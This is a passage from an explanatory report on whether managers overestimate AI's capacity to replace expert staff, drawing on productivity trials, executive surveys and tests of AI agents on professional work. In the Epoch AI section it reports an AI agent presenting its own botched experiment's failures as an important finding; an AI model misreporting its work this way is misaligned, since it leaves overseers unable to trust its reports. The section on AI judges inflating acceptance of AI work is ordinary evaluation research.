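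He and colleagues use a model to show how this leads people to delegate too much. Let *b* be the AI's bias, the gap between its choice and the average person's ideal choice, and let *θ* be the gap between one user's preferences and the average. If the bias averages out to zero across problems, the user's expected loss from delegating is the average of *b*² plus *θ*². A user who anticipates only a share *r* of the bias, and believes that the AI shares a fraction *ρ* of their personal preferences, expects a loss of only *r*² × (average of *b*²) + (1 − *ρ*)² × *θ*². If *r* and *ρ* are both one half, the user expects a quarter of the true loss, and will delegate even when deciding personally would halve the loss. A hospital chief might make the same mistake by assuming that a system that ranks patients by urgency weighs a missed emergency against a wasted bed as the hospital would.

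People also misjudge how much time AI saves. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group to predict how long small tasks would take with and without GPT-4o, and timed another group doing them. People expected the AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. Their predictions for working without AI were nearly right, but they expected a task with AI to take 43 seconds, and it took 86. Just writing the prompt took 49 seconds. On the easiest tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, using the AI made people slower.

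Practice did not correct the mistake. In a further experiment, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the next tasks, while those who had worked alone chose it for 27.7 per cent. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* that participants may have mistaken saved effort for saved time, because they found the tasks less tiring with AI even when it saved no time. The evidence on effort is mixed, however. In another of the group's experiments, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone. All of these tasks took less than five minutes, and none was expert work.

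### METR's trials of software developers

The best-known evidence that skilled professionals misjudge AI comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked economists and machine-learning experts to forecast the result.

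The table compares these estimates with METR's measurements in this trial and in a second one that began in August 2025. Negative numbers mean work went faster with AI, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
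| Measured, February to June 2025 | +19% (+2% to +39%) |
| Measured, second trial, 10 of the original developers | −18% (−38% to +9%) |
| Measured, second trial, 47 new developers | −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. They were free to ignore the AI whenever they expected no help from it, so the slowdown suggests that they often used it when they should not have. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting for responses and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions.

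Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19 or 24 per cent, depending on how one averages the tasks. He also points out that each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without, so the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3 to 82 per cent of the tasks. A developer could therefore correctly remember several tasks on which AI saved time and still misjudge its average effect.

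In the second trial, the problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. METR (2026) reports that some refused to take part, and that 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Because the trial probably missed the people and tasks that gain most from AI, METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than the one it measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that newer models make developers materially faster.

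The original forecast of a 24 per cent saving was badly wrong in early 2025, but it was close to what METR measured among some of the same developers in the following months. The later estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that the forecast was more likely premature than the result of a permanent misunderstanding of what AI can do.

People can exaggerate even a real gain. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. One reason for the gap is that people use AI for extra work that was not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate display for their data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in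 value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

A manager who plans staff cuts from employees' reports of their own speed could cut far too deeply, even if every report is honest. If everyone produces three times as much, a third of the staff can do the same amount of work. But if the value of each person's work rises only 1.4 times, the employer needs 71 per cent of the staff to produce the same value.

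### When people trust machines too little

Some experiments suggest the opposite. In 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes preferred a human forecaster, even when the model had been more accurate. They called this *algorithm aversion*. Later researchers, however, found *algorithm appreciation*, in which people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm.

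Dreyfuss and Raux think their theory could account for both findings. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and childcare. The answers were all equally useless, but some mistakes were easier to understand. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. Strange mistakes reduced trust 75 per cent more than understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39 per cent of the parents who saw strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw understandable ones. Yet Dewey's answers were helpful about 95 per cent of the time. The parents judged the chatbot as they would a person, taking a strange mistake as a sign of general incompetence.

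Vafa and colleagues also found that people were more likely to revise their expectations of an AI after a wrong answer than after a right one. In their model of human beliefs, the chances were 46 per cent and 32 per cent. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of whether they delegated decisions to it, and that a bad first impression could keep them from using it even where it was strong. Professionals can also misuse good advice without rejecting it, as radiologists did in an experiment where accurate AI predictions did not improve their diagnoses.

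Distrust can last because people who don't use a system never see it improve. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this effect in organisations that delegate cautiously and so don't discover what newer AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that, as AI improves, organisations will first adopt it too late, because it still fails at things that people find easy, and then adopt it for too much, including tasks that people do better.

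### Whether administrators make the same mistakes

None of these experiments asked managers to predict how many staff AI could replace. Most participants were members of the public, and the developers were judging their own work, without managers' financial incentives. Common explanations for why managers might overestimate AI therefore rest partly on evidence about other people and partly on conjecture.

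One explanation is that administrators are too far from the work. METR's first trial offers some support, because the economists' and machine-learning experts' forecasts were further off than the developers'. But the experts may have had good reason for their forecasts, which fall in the middle of the 21 to 56 per cent time savings found in earlier experiments on simpler programming tasks. The developers also made a large error, which shows that being close to the work does not guarantee good judgement. METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers because they might judge the gains with less bias than the workers.

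Distance may matter more by limiting what administrators see. Kelly and colleagues' participants saw only an AI's scores and continued to overrate it, while Dreyfuss and Raux's parents saw the mistakes and lost trust in a good system. An administrator usually sees an accuracy figure while a radiologist sees the strange mistakes, so the same AI could look better than it is to the administrator and worse than it is to the radiologist. None of these experiments compared the two groups directly.

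Time records can mislead an administrator in a similar way. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. On a timesheet, the second analyst looks more productive. Lijo tested the idea with an AI model as the checker. When he told it that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none.

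A manager who tries an AI tool personally can also get a misleading impression. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised trial of an AI design tool, participants saved 20 per cent of their time overall. Product managers saved the most, while professional designers had no statistically significant saving. A manager could therefore save time with the tool and wrongly assume that specialists would too. The trial did not test whether managers make that assumption.

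A second explanation is that job descriptions leave out tacit knowledge, the things an expert knows but has never written down. The developers in METR's trial reported that the AI lacked such knowledge about their projects, and it slowed them more on the tasks they knew best. The outside experts made their poor forecasts after reading detailed information about the projects and the trial, much as an administrator might rely on a job description. These results are good evidence that tacit knowledge limited the AI of early 2025, but it is still conjecture that administrators overlook it. A direct test would be to give some managers a written job description, have others spend a week watching the work, and compare both groups' predictions with what an AI system then did.

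Vendor demonstrations are a third possible cause of overestimation. Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment with the named and nameless AI shows that presentation alone can change how much work people hand over, but it involved only 117 people and school mathematics. People also raised their expectations more after the AI solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, which suggests that demonstrations of hard cases would mislead most. A vendor who shows an AI solving a rare and difficult case could persuade a hospital that it will manage the routine ones, even if it doesn't. It is also unknown whether this works on experienced buyers, who may discount a sales pitch.

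The last explanation, that administrators judge AI on easy sample cases, fits these findings less well. In Vafa and colleagues' examples, people who saw an AI answer an easy question correctly hardly changed their expectations for a difficult one. Easy samples should therefore mislead mainly people who don't realize the samples are easy. An administrator without medical training may not know which scans are easy, and even specialists can struggle to tell what is easy for AI. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants were given a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who used the AI were faster than those without it, but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer.

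Small samples are a problem even when the cases are typical. After *n* cases without an error, an observer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). A system that makes no errors in 20 cases could still have an error rate of almost 14 per cent. To rule out a rate above 1 per cent, an administrator would need about 300 error-free cases, drawn at random from the hospital's own work.

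## What managers expect of AI and what they report so far

Most executives say AI has not changed how many people they employ, and most expect no change in the next few years. These findings come from surveys of chief executives and finance chiefs, who decide on staffing, unlike most participants in the experiments on how people judge AI.

### Small effects so far, larger ones expected

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Each executive estimated AI's effect on the firm's employment and productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years and the next three. Although 69 per cent of the firms used some form of AI, most often to generate text, more than 90 per cent of executives reported no effect on employment so far,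 and 89 per cent reported none on productivity. Across all firms, the average effect on employment was close to zero and the average productivity gain was 0.29 per cent.

The US Census Bureau got similar answers from a much larger group of businesses. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 94.6 per cent of firms surveyed in the winter of 2023–24 said AI had not changed their employment in the previous six months. Two years later the figure was 95.7 per cent. The remaining firms split almost evenly between increases and decreases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only about 5 per cent of the firms used AI in the first survey and about 18 per cent in the second, when the Bureau also counted more kinds of use.

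The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to about 3,000 workers in the United States.

| Who made the forecast | Expected effect of AI on productivity | Expected effect of AI on employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| Executives, United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
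| Executives, Britain | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Employees, United States | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Expectations varied widely around these averages. Among the executives, 63 per cent expected no effect on employment, 18 per cent expected a cut of less than 5 per cent, and 8 per cent expected a larger cut. The researchers counted every larger cut as 7.5 per cent when they calculated the average. If those executives actually expected cuts of 20 per cent, the average would be about −1.7 per cent instead of −0.7. The survey therefore can't distinguish a manager who plans to cut a tenth of the staff from one who plans to cut half, although the second is much more likely to be overestimating AI.

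The forecasts also cover all jobs, not only those done by experts. British executives expected the largest cuts in wholesale and retail (2 per cent) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8 per cent), where few employees are experts in the sense used here.

American executives and employees disagree about whether AI will add or remove jobs. Both groups' forecasts depend on more than what AI can do. Executives set their firms' headcount, so they can make a forecast of job cuts come true whether or not AI takes over the work. Sales per employee would then rise for as long as the remaining staff kept up sales. Employees may not know their managers' plans, and they have a reason to hope for more jobs.

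### Whether the forecasts look too high

A gain of 1.4 per cent over three years is a little under half a per cent a year. Yotzov and colleagues cite two estimates by economists that could serve as a comparison, but they differ about twentyfold. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could raise output per worker by 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. The executives expect faster gains than Acemoglu but slower gains than Goldman Sachs. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but that hardly explains the gap between them.

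Executives have been raising their forecasts of job losses from AI. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 per cent over three years. About nine months later, they expected a cut of 1.4 per cent. Better models or a closer look at what AI does in their own firms could justify the increase, but excitement in the press could also have caused it.

The executives had limited experience with AI themselves, using it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. American employees averaged only slightly more, at 1.8 hours. Of the executives, 28 per cent did not use AI at all in a typical week, 41 per cent used it for up to an hour, and only 7 per cent used it for more than five hours. Someone who uses AI this little has to rely on vendors, colleagues and news reports to judge what it can do in a specialist's job. They could overestimate it or underestimate it. For example, a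 person who last tried a chatbot seriously in 2024 would probably underrate the models of late 2026.

### The gap between perceived and implied productivity

Finance chiefs see larger gains from AI than their own figures on revenue and staff imply. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, most of them in late 2025. One question asked how much AI had changed output per worker. Others asked how much it had changed revenue and the number of employees. From the second set of answers, the researchers calculated an implied gain:

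*implied productivity gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI*

If AI raised a firm's revenue by 1 per cent and its headcount by 0.4 per cent, for example, the implied gain would be 0.6 per cent. The finance chiefs perceived an average gain of 1.8 per cent for 2025, but their answers implied only 0.6 per cent. For 2026 they expected a gain of 3.0 per cent, while their answers implied 1.8 per cent.

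Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is delay. A firm may work faster or better this year but not earn the extra revenue until next year. They point out that in each of four broad sectors, the gain finance chiefs perceived in 2025 was about the same as the gain implied by their expectations for 2026.

The other obvious explanation is that finance chiefs overestimate what AI has done. There is independent evidence that people do this. Yu and colleagues timed participants and found that they had expected AI to save far more time than it did. Technical workers in METR's survey reported much larger gains in speed than in the value of their work.

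The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2026. If finance chiefs always see three times the true gain, as the 2025 figures would suggest, a perceived gain of 3.0 per cent in 2026 should come with an implied gain of about 1.0 per cent. If revenue just lags by a year, the implied gain should be about 1.8 per cent. The finance chiefs forecast 1.8 per cent, but this doesn't support the delay explanation, because people who overestimate AI would also expect the revenue to arrive soon. Their answers about 2026 after the year ends would be a better test.

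Even that test would have a weakness, because the implied gain is based on the finance chiefs' opinions of how much revenue and how many jobs AI was responsible for, rather than on company accounts. These opinions may be no more accurate than their opinions of productivity.

AI may also speed up one task while another limits how much a firm produces. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of software work at 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers became more productive at writing code, but the firms' output of finished software did not rise as much. With AI agents, code review took longer, and reviewers sent more of the code back for revision. A finance chief at such a firm could be right that AI helps programmers and still expect too much revenue from it. Unlike a delay, this shortfall would not go away by itself. Falling prices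 could have a similar effect. If competing law firms all use AI to do 2 per cent more work and cut their prices by 2 per cent, their productivity rises but their revenue does not.

National statistics do not show whether AI's gains are delayed or managers have overestimated them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has had a small effect on American productivity growth so far, and attributes the recent pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors. Both findings fit either explanation. Delay is a reasonable guess with good historical precedents, such as the slow productivity gains from computers, but the case for it here depends on forecasts by the managers whose judgement is in doubt.

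Few finance chiefs plan to replace many people with AI, and if their answers are honest, the typical one does not believe that it is about to replace experts. Weighted to represent the American economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce employment by about 0.4 per cent in 2026, or 502,000 jobs, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 78,000 to 925,000. Half of them wrote that AI would replace no roles at their firm, and 44 per cent named at least some. They mostly expected AI to replace clerical work and to enhance professional and technical work. By 2028 they expected the share of routine clerical jobs in their workforce to fall by 2.2 percentage points and the share of skilled technical jobs to rise by 1.4. Asked why they invested in AI, they rated lower labour costs at 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4 and more efficient production at 2.9.

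### Tax advisers who put automation below the official figure

The most direct evidence that employers underestimate automation comes from a German experiment. Between November 2024 and April 2025, Brüll and colleagues invited everyone on the country's official register of tax advisers to take part, and used answers from 1,736 of them. Most ran small practices, with a median of nine employees. Each adviser estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. The researchers compared the estimates with figures from the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency.

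They then divided the advisers at random into four groups. One group saw only its own estimates again. The other three also saw the official figures for the two less skilled occupations, the two more skilled ones, or all four. Afterwards everyone gave new estimates and answered questions about hiring, dismissals, revenue, profit and wages.

| Occupation | Official share of tasks that can be automated | Advisers who gave a lower figure | Average rise in estimates after seeing all four official figures |
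|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax adviser | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

The new information did not change how many people the advisers planned to hire or dismiss. Brüll and colleagues also matched the advisers to job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies they posted. The advisers' expectations for revenue growth rose by 1.6 percentage points and for profit growth by 2.6, but for wage growth by only 0.3. The share planning extra training also rose by about 5 points, from 76 per cent.

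German law largely fixes the fees for tax advice, so a practice whose clerks work faster earns more mainly by serving more clients. Clerks were also scarce, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed clerk in 2023. Such an employer has good reason to use AI to take on more work rather than cut staff.

### Whether the official figure is right

The advisers underestimated automation only if the official figures are a fair standard. The Job-Futuromat calculates them as follows:

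*automatable share = number of core tasks that a computer could do ÷ number of all core tasks × 100*

The official figure counts every core task equally, however long it takes. Suppose a clerk has five core tasks and software can do four of them, but the fifth, advising clients, fills half the week. The official figure would be 80 per cent, although software could take over at most half of the clerk's hours. An adviser who estimated by hours would correctly give a lower number.

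The figures also measure only what is technically possible, not what the software costs, whether the law allows its use or whether clients accept it. Some advisers said they still hire clerks, whose tasks are supposedly all automatable, because clients want someone to talk to in confidence and some still deliver a year's receipts in a box for the practice to sort. The law also requires a licensed adviser for certain filings, such as those for limited companies. The rating of 100 per cent mostly reflects accounting software that existed before generative AI. Practices have been competing hard to hire clerks, so the rating does not mean that they can do without them.

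The comparison has another problem for clerks, because estimates cannot exceed 100 per cent and every adviser who gave a lower figure counts as having underestimated. The figure of 99.3 per cent is therefore almost useless as a measure of bias. The result for auditors is more informative, because advisers could easily have guessed above 57 per cent, but 89 per cent of them guessed below it.

Other evidence suggests that such ratings are only a rough guide to real use. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of American workers which tasks they use AI for. Exposure scores explained some of the differences in use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. In most occupations, fewer than half of the workers used AI. Brüll and colleagues note that German occupations in which a large share of tasks could be automated have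 tended to grow more slowly, although some have still grown.

The official figures probably overstate how many people an employer could replace, though they may now understate what software can do, because the researchers looked them up in November 2024 and AI has improved greatly since. The advisers probably did underrate the technology, at least for the more skilled occupations, but the experiment can't show that they underrated how far it could replace their staff. It also provides little evidence about hospital administrators or the heads of large agencies, because the advisers do the work themselves and may see difficulties that a distant manager overlooks. An earlier German study found that workers underestimated automation in their own occupations, but it used the same official figures and so has the same weaknesses.

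### Standardised and complex tasks

German managers in 2026 were less willing to use AI for work that needs judgement than for routine work, which suggests that they did not overestimate it across the board. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) sent a one-page questionnaire to the chief executives of 11,748 firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and consulting, and analysed replies from 1,435 firms. In an earlier round of the survey, about 73 per cent of respondents were chief executives or board members.

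Each manager imagined that their firm needed extra long-term capacity for typical entry-level work. Half, chosen at random, read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or answering routine customer enquiries. The others read about tasks that need professional judgement and knowledge of the context, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. All then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

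The average was 3.2 for standardised tasks and about half a point lower for complex ones. The managers also rated the importance of having a person review the AI's output, giving it 4.3 out of 5 even for standardised tasks and 0.15 points more for complex ones.

These managers evidently distinguish between tasks, and they expect to pay for checking. Their ratings do not show whether they are right about which tasks AI can do. Current models can interpret information and write individual recommendations quite well, so some managers may be too cautious about complex tasks. Others may be too confident about routine enquiries, where a wrong answer can also be expensive. The scenario was hypothetical and mentioned neither wages nor the price of the AI, so the same managers may act differently when filling a real vacancy.

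Before reading the scenario, the managers had said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years:

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level staff | Experienced staff |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that managers would want a greater number of experienced people to supervise the AI, but a quarter expected to hire fewer. These answers come closest to a belief that AI can replace experts, though they show only the direction of the change, not its size. Hiring fewer people is also a milder step than dismissing current staff. Employment records are needed to check whether firms have hired fewer juniors.

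Among managers whose firms had lost revenue and who expected it to fall again, 41 per cent thought AI would reduce the hiring of experienced staff, compared with 23 per cent at firms with steadier or mixed revenue. AI is unlikely to be better at expert work in firms that are losing sales. These firms may look harder for savings, or their managers may attribute some cuts to AI that they would have made anyway.

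About two-thirds of the respondents to this survey used AI at least several times a week, and they were 0.39 points more willing than the others to use it instead of hiring. If managers overestimated AI because they rarely used it, the frequent users should have been more sceptical. But people who already believe in AI are also likely to use it more, so the comparison doesn't show how experience affects a manager's judgement.

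### Why polls by consultancies deserve less weight

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the results of McKinsey's widely quoted poll on AI in business. Among respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling up AI agents. The poll had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, and 36 per cent of them worked at organisations of that size, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. By comparison, the Census Bureau put the share of American businesses using AI at 18 per cent at the end of 2025.

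A gap that large could arise without anyone answering falsely, because a big company is much more likely than a corner shop to use AI somewhere. Yotzov and colleagues also found a far higher rate than the Census Bureau did. Still, the gap means that McKinsey's results are not a reliable description of the typical employer. Consultancies also sell advice on adopting AI, so they have an interest in what their polls find.

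Online polls that pay people to answer also risk attracting respondents who lie about their jobs. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80 per cent of participants in such surveys were impostors. To avoid this, the American and British surveys they use recruit executives by telephone, confirm their positions and pay them nothing. The same questions about who answered and who paid apply to polls on whether executives regret AI layoffs.

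### Checking forecasts against what happened

No study appears to have compared managers' forecasts about AI with what later happened at the same firms. A few come close.

Yotzov and colleagues compared executives' ordinary forecasts of sales and employment with what happened at the same firms a year later, and regard the forecasts as accurate. Firms that expected more growth usually grew more, but the slope of the relationship was only about 0.47 for employment and 0.49 for sales. When one firm's forecast of employment growth was 10 percentage points higher than another's, its actual growth was on average only 4.7 points higher. Executives who expected unusually large increases or decreases therefore tended to overestimate them. If forecasts about AI behave the same way, the few executives who expect deep cuts are the most likely to be wrong, even if the average forecast is about right.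 That is only a guess, because these forecasts covered total growth over one year, and AI's effect over three years may be harder or easier to predict.

Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) reports no measurable link between management's optimism about AI and productivity. This suggests that optimism has been a poor guide to results so far. Managers may still be right, since expressing optimism is different from predicting gains by a certain date.

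In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, the Danish researchers Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) matched firms' survey answers to later payroll records. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 was 11 per cent lower, relative to its earlier trend, than at firms that had not adopted AI. The whole difference came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people.

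This is hard to reconcile with what executives say in surveys. More than 90 per cent of those in the four-country survey saw no effect on employment, and the American finance chiefs expected job cuts at large firms and small job gains at small ones. The countries and firms differ, and early adopters may have slowed their hiring for other reasons. Executives may also not notice AI's effect when it consists of vacancies they never opened, in which case surveys understate its effect so far. The Danish study does not settle whether managers overestimate AI, because the firms had not said beforehand what they expected.

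The existing surveys could eventually help test managers' forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat theirs every six months and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea. The British forecasts from early 2025 run until early 2028, and those from all four countries until about the end of 2028. Asking the same executives again would show whether they think their forecasts came true. To check their accuracy, researchers would have to link the answers to payroll records, as in Denmark, and measure whether AI took over the work of the people who left.

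## Tests of AI on complete professional assignments

Surveys record what managers expect of AI, but only tests of its work can show whether they expect too much. Since 2025, several research groups and companies have given AI whole assignments that professionals are paid to do. The best result ranges from 24 to 98 per cent across these tests, so managers with very different beliefs about replacing experts can each find a test that supports them.

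### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring whether a customer would accept AI's work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, released it in October 2025. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and was worth $200. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, give averages of 29 hours and $600. They add that every freelancer had at least 2,000 hours of experience on the platform Upwork, and that the projects lean towards multimedia because judges must be able to see or hear the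 result.

An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to work through many steps, receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human judges then compare this work with the professional's, as a reasonable client would. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's work at least as good.

| Date | Best performer | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
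|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July rate comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*; The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent. The November rate comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others, as reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). In that comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 reached about 21.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8 per cent, so an employer's choice of model could halve or double the rate.

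Work that fails can still look good. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier models had, but on close inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

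The length of a project is a poor guide to whether AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety found that AI's success rates stayed flat or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer. Models finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. A manager who assumes that AI will take over the short jobs first would often be wrong about which jobs it can do.

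An accepted AI project can also cost more than a single attempt, because failed attempts cost money too. In July the testers capped spending at $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. If every attempt used the full $150, each accepted project would cost about $950 (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with the average $600 that clients paid. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, the cost would be about $363. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces a lower price than the previous version's. These figures exclude the pay of whoever inspects all 240 projects to find the good ones.

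### When AI judges AI

Employers may be tempted to save that pay by having AI inspect the work. The Center for AI Safety's team tried this with an advanced AI agent as the judge. The agent opens both pieces of work in real applications, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the agent's strictness until its results for four older models matched those of human judges, then used it on two newer models.

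| Models | Accepted by human judges | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

At these rates, human judges accepted 20 of Opus 4.8's 240 projects, and the automated judge accepted 45. The human judges must therefore have rejected at least 25 of those 45. A manager who sent all 45 to clients could expect the clients to reject more than half.

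A manager would have had good reason to trust the automated judge, because its ratings had agreed with human ratings on the older models. The error appeared only when the models improved, which is also when a manager is most likely to reconsider staffing. The automated ratings also exaggerated the improvement. They put Opus 4.8's success rate at about six times that of the older models, while human ratings put it at two and a half times. Dividing the automated rates by a fixed number would not correct them, because they were 2.9 times the human rate for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times for Opus 4.8.

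The Center for AI Safety attributes the inflation to the difficulty of inspecting the work. To detect GPT-5.5's fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D project in professional software and look at the shapes. AI agents were weak at using such software, so the AI judge shared the weakness of the agents it was grading. The testing method may have made the inflation worse. In the July tests, an AI critic reviewed each piece of work and the agent revised it until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. This probably removed only the faults that AI can see, though the team did not test that idea.

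An automated judge is still useful for choosing between products, because it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did (a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Newer judges may also be more accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that this model scored 72.6 per cent on a test of computer use, up from 65.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, in about half the time. But a manager can't assume that a newer judge is accurate, and checking takes little work. A professional who inspected five of the 45 accepted projects at random would have had about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one bad one.

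### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelance projects come with a clear brief, while employees often have to work out what their employer needs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested AI on this kind of work using tasks from its own staff. In a small first test in February 2026, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks, and they failed all of them.

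The October version was larger, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

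The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task", because Epoch would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models, it allowed them too little text to finish their answers, and 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Although Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style, it designed a chart too cluttered to read easily.

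The models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis. In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including the newly released Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees.

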